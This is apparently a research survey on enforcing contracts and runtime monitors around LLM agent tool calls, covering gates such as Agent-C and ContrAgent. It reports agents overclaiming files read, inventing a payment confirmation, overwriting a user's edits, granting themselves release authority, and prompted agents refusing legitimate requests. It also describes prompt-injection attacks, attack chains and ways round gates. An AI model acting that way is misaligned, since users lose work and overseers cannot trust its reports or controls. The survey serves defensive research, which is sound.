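Three of the paper's authors then reviewed all of the agents' work for most steps and a random sample for the two largest. They made 17,428 judgements. Two worked independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They couldn't see the code either when they checked the descriptions for neutrality or reviewed the expected contracts.

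### Having a check and having an adequate one

Only 5.3% of the agents' call sites satisfy their whole expected contract. The median call site satisfies a third of it, and 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints are unmet. The agents look safer by the usual measure, whether a guard is present, because 82% of call sites have code checks both before and after the call.

The 5.3% makes enforcement look worse than it is, because a single gap is enough to fail a call site. A site with four expected constraints, each met independently with a probability of 37%, would meet all four only 2% of the time. Even at 80% each, it would do so only 41% of the time. The 63% of expected constraints that are not fully met is therefore more informative. Most of these are partly checked (39% of all expected constraints), meaning the code covers only some values or paths. Another 15% have no counterpart in the code,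 5% conflict with what the code does, and 4% are checked too late or too weakly.

The results by stage seem contradictory at first:

| Stage | Existing constraints that code checks | Expected constraints unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call (preconditions) | 86% | 62% |
| In the request | 25% | 47% |
| After the call (postconditions) | 97% | 72% |

Postconditions have both the most code checks and the most gaps because the two columns have different denominators. If a program runs ten tests on whether a reply is well formed and none on whether it is acceptable, code checks 100% of its existing constraints. The most common mechanisms after a call are cleaning up the reply (557 instances) and retrying after an error (479). Only 114 instances compare a value with a list or range of permitted values.

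The coding agent Codewhale checks whether a reply contains a marked block of code and, if so, runs the code without checking whether anyone approved it. In one of the researchers' tests, the model refused a malicious request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the refusal as code.

Thin postconditions predate language models. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) studied 21 conventional projects that used contracts and found that preconditions tended to have more clauses than postconditions. Thin postconditions matter more around a model call, where a postcondition is guaranteed only if something checks it.

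### Failing open and failing closed

When a check can't produce a result, it fails open if the program carries on as though the check had passed, and fails closed if the program does not proceed.

Gemini CLI has an optional security checker that uses a language model to write a policy for the user's request and enforce it on tool calls. When the checker sends the model a proposed call, the model should return a decision to allow it, deny it or ask the user. However, Weng and colleagues found that the code also allows the call if the reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request to the model fails. Two later guards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but the checker returns an ordinary approval instead. Eiffel's exceptions avoid this problem by distinguishing failure from success.

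This checker is off by default, according to the Gemini CLI settings page, so the flaw affects only people who turned the checker on, presumably for more protection.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because every tool call stops if the model behind the checker is unavailable. For refunds that is probably acceptable, since a person can take over and a late refund does less harm than one sent to a stranger. Elsewhere, Gemini CLI does fail closed by turning a rule that requires the user's confirmation into a refusal when no user is present. If the folder with an administrator's rules has the wrong permissions, the program ignores those rules. This prevents an intruder from planting rules there, but it also removes any restrictions the administrator had set, so it is harder to say which behaviour is safer.

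### Which gaps lead to failures

Ten patterns cover 99% of the 1,697 gaps. The researchers checked whether a bad value, from an attacker or a model's own mistake, could pass through each gap to code that would act on it, and they ruled out 83% of the gaps as security risks. In 716 cases the gap arose before the model had replied, in 303 other checks stopped the bad value, and in 132 the bad value could only crash a run or lower its quality.

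That left 290 gaps, but many were unrelated to the harm. For example, a program that runs unapproved code may also fail to reject empty replies, but rejecting them wouldn't stop it from running the code. In 114 cases, enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the harmful path. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Gaps | Harmful path exists | Constraint would block or narrow it |
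|---|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't check the inputs to the call | 330 | 7 | 3 |
| Program doesn't check the content of the reply | 253 | 81 | 20 |
| Program checks the format only partly | 249 | 72 | 11 |
| Check fails open | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Program doesn't compare the proposed action with those on offer | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Check covers only some paths | 101 | 30 | 23 |

The most common gap is almost harmless by this measure. Failing open also scores low, perhaps because it usually matters only when something else has already gone wrong. Fixing the gap in the fifth row looks like the best use of a developer's time, because comparing a tool's name with a list takes little code.

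The 114 gaps come from 60 underlying flaws, which the researchers call mechanisms. They triggered 38 of these, in 19 of the 40 agents. Some needed no attacker. In all five test runs, the agent JARVIS chose a tool that wasn't among its candidates, because the model had made up an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue. In the browser agent Skyvern, the policy engine denied a forbidden action every time, but the code that carried out actions never read the verdict. This violates Schneider's first assumption, that the monitor can stop the program.

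In 15 of the 22 cases where a mechanism never triggered, this was because the model, or a safety filter in front of it, declined to produce the bad value. That protection can disappear when a developer switches models. The tests used one substitute model, deepseek-v4-flash, so they show that these failures are possible but not how often they would occur with each agent's usual model.

### Repairing the code

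For each of the 38 mechanisms, Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest patch that enforced the missing constraint. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. All 38 stopped the original failure, 35 also stopped a variant of it, and 23 closed every related path.

The other 15 repairs were partial. Some needed a judgement about meaning that pattern matching couldn't make, while others relied on a sandbox without a hard boundary or needed infrastructure that a patch couldn't add. In three cases, the unrepaired part was outside the constraint or was a risk that the agent's developers had deliberately accepted.

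The researchers also tried a weaker repair on three mechanisms: labelling outside text as untrusted in the prompt. The label removed the effect in one case and made no difference in another. In the third, the effect had not occurred even without the label.

These results show that ordinary code can stop known failures, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies the patch, since the same people wrote the attacks and the repairs. They also give little information about whether the patches block legitimate actions. The agents' existing tests passed wherever the researchers could run them, but they could do so for only 19 of the 38 patched mechanisms.

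### How far to trust the expected contracts

The 63% depends on the expected contracts, and another analyst might have written different ones. The main statistical support for them is the reviewers' agreement, which varies with the measure used. For the neutrality of the first agent's descriptions, agreement was 0.92 on Gwet's AC1 but only 0.33 on the more familiar Cohen's kappa. For the expected constraints, the figures were 0.95 and 0.60.

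AC1 and kappa both have the form (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, but they calculate E differently. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 items, and only two of their rejections coincide. They agree on 94 items, which gives an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.37. The researchers preferred AC1 because kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost all answers are the same. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites support for that choice, but also a warning that AC1 rests on a different model and so isn't simply a corrected kappa. Both numbers are informative in the example because the reviewers agree that most items are fine, but not on which ones are faulty.

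They were also judging contracts that a model had already proposed, which is easier than writing them independently. Because all four agents ran on the same model, separating what they saw could not remove any blind spots they shared.

The expected contracts could be too lenient or too strict. They would be too lenient if details of the code leaked into the first agent's description. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The contracts could be too strict because the method assigns each constraint to the earliest stage that can decide it. A program that checks the condition later is therefore counted as having a gap, although Meyer would have accepted a single check. The 303 gaps that other checks made harmless suggest that this matters. The 38 triggered failures are firmer evidence because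 they happened in running code.

Users' complaints can provide evidence of failures without anyone first defining the contract an agent should meet. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents. In each report, a particular model reply had triggered the failure. The largest group, 108 reports, concerned silent errors, where the agent returned a plausible but wrong result with no warning. When the model had ignored an instruction, 54 of 67 failures were silent, because the reply was still well formed. The sample includes only reports that attracted discussion, so it can't show how common such failures are.

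Many of the repairs that developers accepted were simple code checks, for example of a tool's name or arguments. But developers didn't think such checks would always work. After Codex overwrote a user's edits without permission, the user suggested that the program check the file's version before each change. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

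## What does a check before every tool call guarantee?

A gate deals with missing checks by putting one program between the model and all of its tools. When the model proposes a call, the gate checks it against the trace and the current data, then either lets it run or returns a reason for refusing it. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, an early proposal for such a gate, guarantees only that an action the gate lets through breaks none of the written rules. It does not try to detect malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Later systems differ mainly in which rules a developer can write and how the gate evaluates them.

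### Rules that fire on events

The simplest gates attach rules to events. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In their notation, a rule against refunding other people's orders looks like this:

```
rule @stranger_refund
trigger refund
check !customer_owns_order
enforce stop
end
```

The program evaluates the rule whenever the agent is about to call `refund`. The check describes the forbidden case, so the rule stops the agent if the customer does not own the order. A rule can instead make the program request the user's permission, run a fixed action, or report the violation to the model and let it choose again.

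`customer_owns_order` is a function the developer writes. It can read the agent's earlier steps, but the language has no notation for requiring one call to come before another. A developer who wants "identify before refund" has to write code that searches the past calls, and the gate is only as reliable as that code.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. For the robot, hazardous outcomes fell from as much as 79% to zero in all ten categories of dangerous task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of those run because they were harmless. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the tests don't show how often a rule would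 catch a danger its author hadn't thought of.

### Asking a solver about every call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a gate named Agent-C, whose language does express order. It has five constructs:

- **Before:** a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
- **After:** a call to one tool requires a later call to another.
- **Seq:** the trace must contain two particular calls in a given order.
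- **Forall:** every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

Conditions can compare arguments, use the outputs of earlier calls, and look up current data through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. For the shop, the identification rule becomes

∀t: tool(t) = refund → ∃s < t: tool(s) = find_user ∧ output(s) = owner(order(t))

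Before every refund, a lookup must have returned the owner of the order being refunded. Checking for the owner prevents the mistake from the first section, where identifying Ana also unlocked a refund of Ben's order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and all the rules to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the session could still end with every rule satisfied.

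Suppose the model first proposes to refund Ana's order o1. The rule requires an earlier lookup, which no later event can supply, so the conditions are unsatisfiable and the gate rejects the refund. Once a lookup has returned Ana's account, the same refund passes. A refund of o2 still fails because o2 belongs to Ben.

When Agent-C rejects a call from a model with open weights, it deletes only that call and has the model generate another from that point. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models don't provide, so Agent-C resubmits the whole prompt to closed models. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message that the model reads before its next attempt. A call runs only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so Agent-C also rejects a call when the solver times out.

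Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the specification before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, so it doesn't cover two agents refunding the same order at once.

### Running the refund rule through an automaton

ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses contracts that pair an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies bad data, the fault lies with the environment, just as Meyer blamed a false precondition on the caller.

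Both parts are formulas of temporal logic over finite traces, so they apply to sessions that end. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads events. ContrAgent computes these states as it needs them.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, an approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Leaving out their further requirement that every session contain an approval, the automaton needs three states:

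- **Waiting:** nobody has approved a refund yet. An approval leads to Approved and any refund leads to Broken.
- **Approved:** a refund above $42 leads to Broken, and every other event leaves the state unchanged.
- **Broken:** no event leads out of this state.

The gate refuses any call that would lead to Broken:

| Proposed call | Current state | State it would lead to | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
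| look up order | Waiting | Waiting | runs |
| refund $40 | Waiting | Broken | refused |
| get approval | Waiting | Approved | runs |
| refund $50 | Approved | Broken | refused |
| refund $40 | Approved | Approved | runs |

After a refusal, the automaton stays in the same state. The agent could repeat the last call indefinitely, because the limit applies to each refund separately. To prevent this, the shop needs another rule, such as "at most one refund". ContrAgent keeps a counter for that rule outside the automaton.

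### Rules that require a later action

The rule "an email follows every refund" needs only two states, Settled and Owed. A refund moves the session from Settled to Owed, and an email moves it back. There is no Broken state, so the gate never blocks a call. If the session ends in Owed, the rule has been violated, but there is no call to block.

ContrAgent responds by asking the agent to send the email, and it records a failure if the agent doesn't. Agent-C marks the session as ended in error, and its theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end normally. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) leave rules of this kind to a check after the run. A stricter rule, that the agent's next action after a refund must be the email, does have a Broken state, so the gate can refuse every other call. But the agent can still stop, like Schneider's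 seller, and never send the email.

Solvers and automata can also give different results when such a rule conflicts with a prohibition. Suppose the shop forbids emails to customers who have opted out, and a customer opts out and then asks for a refund. Agent-C checks all the rules together, so it would find that no continuation satisfies both and block the refund. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it would allow the refund, block the email and report a failure at the end. Its pre-deployment test for conflicting contracts wouldn't detect the problem, because the test only requires that some session satisfy them all, and a session without refunds does. The shop should pay the refund and correct its rules, so neither outcome is right.

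Automata run faster. ContrAgent's median check took less than a millisecond on all four of its benchmarks. The open model Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without it. The 480 seconds include the time spent generating replacement calls.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, three times each. They compared it with AgentSpec, with DynaGuard (a language model that judges each call against the written policy), and with no gate. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and success is the share in which it also completed the task.

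| Model and gate | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
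| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

In the paper's headline result, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because they include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without a gate, Claude broke a rule in 22 of these.

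Kamath and colleagues also report that the success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The rates are lower when the results in the table are pooled (66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5), but each model still gains about three points. Both models date from the second half of 2025, and nobody appears to have rerun Agent-C on newer ones.

AgentSpec's lower conformance may partly reflect how Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules rather than limits in its language, since its checks can contain arbitrary code. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded slightly more often with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

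The theorem predicts the 100%, so a lower figure would reveal a bug in the software, as long as the evaluation uses the same rules as the gate. The 100% means that no executed call broke the written specification, given the facts that the gate received. The paper also reports that Agent-C reduced harm to 0%, but this adds no information, since a run counts as harmful only if the agent also violated the policy.

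An agent can follow a rule and still do the wrong thing if the rule is wrong. Agent-C's rule for refund methods accepts the original payment method and any other whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy this rule, and only another rule or the tool's own code could block it.

The facts that a check relies on can also be wrong. Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed` to record a customer's consent, but the model itself calls this tool. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the check still passes.

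An agent can also conform without completing its task. With Agent-C, Claude conformed in every airline task but completed fewer than half of them.

Labels that don't come from the gate's own rules measure its accuracy better. Li and colleagues built a solver-based gate for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and tools whose documentation sets limits on their use. On 152 labelled runs, the gate found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It assumes that the trace is complete, so it can't detect a violation inside a script that the agent runs as a single call.

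### Violations that no rule covers

Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but it blocked calls in live sessions on only one of them:

| Benchmark | What ContrAgent checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Live calls in seven service domains | Agent completed 90% of permitted tasks and avoided 98% of forbidden ones |
| AgentDojo | Recorded runs with malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% |
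| R-Judge | 571 recorded conversations, some unsafe | Found 87% of unsafe records, and 97% of alarms were correct |
| τ²-bench | 4,464 recorded runs in three service domains | Many successful runs broke a rule |

In SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the rules completed 91% of permitted tasks but avoided only 32% of forbidden ones. With the rules in its prompt, it avoided 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones, because it began to refuse legitimate requests. This drop in completion grew with the number of rules. In tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with a gate that checked every tool call completed all of them. With a weaker model, the prompted agent avoided only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the gated agent still avoided 98%.

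A larger test on SOPBench was less favourable. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models, and the contracts caught about 75% of them. Giving the monitor the correct value of the most influential fact raised this only to 75.4%, so the researchers attribute the remaining misses to behaviour that no contract covered. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

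The AgentDojo result depends on information that a real deployment may lack. ContrAgent blocked calls whose target came from a tool output and wasn't on a list of legitimate targets, and the researchers compiled that list partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. The test also used recorded runs, so it can't show what an agent would have tried after a call was blocked.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, illustrates how much a violation count depends on which rules it includes. Claude 3.7 completed 59.6% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but it never got through all four without breaking a rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke the same one, which forbids sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59% of the tasks four times with no violation, so a matter of formatting accounts for almost the whole gap.

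### Why a refusal can raise task success

Part of the rise in success with Agent-C comes from the scoring. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule, so an agent that opens an order before identifying the customer scores zero even if it then does everything right. If a gate makes it identify the customer first, the same outcome counts as a success. Without a gate, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of shop tasks, so it could not have scored above 38%. Claude's four-point gain on shop tasks is smaller than the 7% of tasks in which it had broken a rule, so the scoring could explain all of it.

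Refusals can also improve the outcome. Because τ-bench scores the final database, one wrongful change can fail a task the agent otherwise handled well. A refusal leaves the database unchanged and can show the model which condition is unmet. In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, a customer gave Qwen3-8B an order number and the model immediately tried to open the order. After Agent-C refused, the model looked the customer up by name and zip code, then completed the exchange. It found an action that would satisfy the unmet precondition, much as a planner would.

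*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests this on τ²-bench's airline tasks with gates that read the database before each change. A gate might check whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, and it returns a structured reason if it refuses the change. The gates read only data that the agent could have read itself. They kept a meaningful share of runs from leaving the database in the wrong state, and the improvement appeared again on a separate set of tasks.

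Correctly refusing a tool call helps only if the model acts on the refusal. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent because the agent didn't try again after receiving an explanation of the refusal, although it was free to.

An incorrect refusal can stop an agent from completing its task. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes on τ²-bench's shop and airline tasks, with and without three kinds of gate. One checked the evidence before a change, another sent a rejected change back to the agent to correct, and the last handed the case to a person. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of episodes, and adding gates did not significantly reduce that rate. In the episodes Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's identification.

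Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to a violation on seven open-weight models. The tasks use artificial tools that do arithmetic, and the agent has to call them in a prescribed order. "Block and warn" refuses a call once but lets it through if the model repeats it unchanged, so it is closer to a reminder than to a gate. "Soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives each model's compliance score, which is the weighted share of rules that it satisfied:

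| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had complied best without them. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Ending the run gave three models their lowest score, since a stopped agent can't complete the remaining steps. In a real shop, it could also leave a transaction half finished, such as an order marked as returned with no refund paid. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps.

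### Training on the rules

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. If V is the set of violated rules and each rule i has a weight wᵢ, the score is

C = 1 − (sum of wᵢ over V) / (sum of all wᵢ)

An agent that satisfies rules with weights 3 and 1 but breaks one with weight 2 scores 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. This gives it credit for partial compliance, whereas a pass-or-fail score would give it nothing to learn from until it satisfied every rule.

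Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short tasks. On two kinds of task absent from the training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark, the trained model averaged 9 tool calls per task instead of 50 and answered correctly 57% of the time instead of 13%. These gains can't be attributed to the temporal rules alone, because the rules supplied only half of the reward. A quarter came from correct answers and another quarter from similarity to a reference trace.

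Training makes violations rarer but does not rule any out, so a model with a compliance score of 0.80 still needs its tool calls checked before they run wherever a single wrong call would be harmful.

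## How does the checker know whether a precondition is true?

Before a refund, the shop's gate must check that the customer owns the order, that the order was delivered and that the customer consented. It can check these facts only in a record, and if the record is wrong, a correct rule gives a wrong answer. Agent-C, for example, recorded consent through a tool that the model called, so the model could create the evidence that it had permission.

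### Facts from tools, customers and the model

A tool result is good evidence of what the tool's database holds, such as an order's status. But a tool that reads email returns text that anyone could have written, so an account number in a bank's list of past payments deserves more trust than one in an email. The customer's messages are the best evidence of consent, because only the customer can give it, but they are poor evidence of identity, because anyone can type "I am Ben".

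The model's own statements are the weakest evidence that a precondition is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with the transcripts. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent had seen no distinctive line. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. That share varied by model, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. An agent may be more accurate about a single confirmation than about a long reading task, but no gate should rely on the agent's word. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button, reported a "Payment has been completed" dialog that no tool output contained,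 and then created calendar events for the booking.

The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, and lets each confirmation cover only one change.

### Rules about data and time

The rule "no refund before identification" needed a separate copy for each customer. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, puts all the copies into one formula. "First-order" means that the formula can refer to every customer or order, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) compares each event to a small database that the formula can query. A rule that every refund needs the customer's approval from the past 24 hours looks like this:

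G ∀c, o: refund(c, o) → ONCE[0, 24] approved(c, o)

ONCE means "at some point in the past", and the brackets limit how far back the monitor looks. If Ana approves a refund of order o1 at 9:00 on Monday, a refund of o1 passes at 15:00 that day but fails on Wednesday. A refund of o2 fails at any time because the approval names a different order. The monitor can decide each case immediately because the rule depends only on past events.

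*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) showed how a program can check formulas in metric first-order temporal logic as events arrive, and *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that does this.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well general MFOTL rules detect attacks on agents. They wrote five rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of action:

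- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data to others
- operating a device or changing its settings

The researchers replayed published traces from three benchmarks instead of running agents. The tests of ContrAgent also used two of these benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentDojo, which contains hidden instructions. The third, STAC, contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful action. A script assigned each tool to a type by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name, and recognised approvals by words such as "confirm".

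| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

On STAC, the researchers' own program, an unmodified copy of MonPoly and two other monitors all flagged the same 347 chains. This is good evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but not that the rules themselves are right.

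The last row is the benign firing rate, the share of legitimate runs that a monitor flags. With only 123 such runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. At the measured rate of 29.3%, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, there would be about 41 false alarms for every correct one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls. The rate also doesn't show how many tasks would fail if the rules did block calls, since an agent might recover from a refusal or the user might approve the action.

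The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four domains:

| Domain | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

A banking agent's job includes moving money, so legitimate runs contain the same kinds of action as attacks.

On R-Judge, the same rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. The researchers attribute the low detection rate to harm in the content of messages, such as unsafe advice. But ContrAgent's contracts found 87% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, so the five rules themselves must be part of the problem.

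### Why the rules ignored history

The rule about money flags a payment if no approval came before it:

payment(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)

AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the second half of the formula is always true and the formula reduces to payment(a). The rule now depends only on the type of action, not on what happened earlier, and a list of forbidden tool names would give the same verdicts. The traces also lack timestamps, so the checker can't check any time limit.

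Better record-keeping alone would not supply the approvals. Every AgentDojo run has one user message, which states the task at the start, so nobody can approve what the agent later proposes. That message may grant permission, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the rules count only tool calls as approvals. STAC has several user messages per chain, but only three of its 483 chains contain permission before the harmful step.

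An approval in the trace may also be weak evidence that a precondition is true. One STAC chain has the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor missed this attack because `confirm_for_deletion` satisfied the rule. The monitor received only each event's type and the chain's number, not who had confirmed what.

Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, whose policy requires confirmation before a change. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything, always in reply to a message from the agent. Agent traces can therefore contain usable approvals. But a fair test of rules about history needs both approvals and attacks, and τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

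### Rules that use the payee

AgentDojo records some data that a checker can use. Suppose two banking agents each read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. One pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while the other pays an account number that an attacker put in an email and that appears nowhere else. Both agents call the same tools in the same order, but a rule can distinguish the runs by requiring the payee to appear in earlier account data. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to appear in a field such as a contact or a meeting participant.

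| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace: anything sent without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The banking figures are lower than before because each row covers a single rule. Both new rules lose some detections but remove a larger share of the false alarms. The samples are small, but across 700 legitimate banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't have added any, because it only flags payments that the general rule also flags.

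A 24% flag rate on legitimate runs is still too high for a gate that refuses every run it flags. People pay new landlords and suppliers, and the gate would need a genuine approval for those payments.

Provenance records can also be corrupted. But binding each fact to the lookup that produced it fixed the weakness that Kekatos and colleagues tested, and it did not change the results in the table.

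### What a trace should record

The researchers propose that each event in a trace have twelve fields. For the refund tool, they would make these checks possible:

| Fields | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | Which order the refund is for and who gets the money |
| `actor`, `approval_id` | Which approval covers the refund and who gave it |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | Whether the approval is recent and belongs to this conversation |
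| `source`, `trust_domain` | Whether the payment details came from the shop's records or from a message |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the order was delivered and what the refund changed |

The attack benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient, but no clock times, session identifiers or states, so the researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate rules with time limits. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepts an export of data 12 hours after consent and flags the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule works as written, but it doesn't show how often real agents would break it.

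### Monitors for place, time and meaning

Some preconditions depend on facts that no single kind of monitor handles well. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry ammunition across the front line. To enforce this rule, a gate has to check where the aircraft is, whether it received the marking earlier, and whether the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition.

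Their system divides these questions among three monitors that read the same stream of events. MonPoly can check the rules about time. The monitor for place is separate because it has to work out what is reachable through a network that can change during the mission, and no single MFOTL formula can express reachability for networks of every size. The monitor for meaning can report that a rule is "presumably" violated, and the operator chooses whether such a verdict blocks the call.

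The researchers tested the system on nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences. Each monitor alone stopped two attacks, and the best pair stopped six. All three together stopped eight, or nine if presumed violations also blocked the call, and refused no legitimate sequence. However, the researchers had designed the attacks around their own rules, and a perfect score on nine cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30%. The monitor for meaning is a fixed list of words, so a paraphrase would get past it.

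In 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner that ignored the rules, the gate cut violations from 77% to zero. Deliveries fell from 100% to 85% because some missions had no permitted destination within reach.

The researchers then looked for ways around the gate and found two serious flaws. Three tools could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself the authority to release a record. They extended the check to all such tools and changed the rules so that only an approval from someone other than the agent counts. A monitor can apply the approval rule only if the trace records who acted.

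### When a true precondition becomes false

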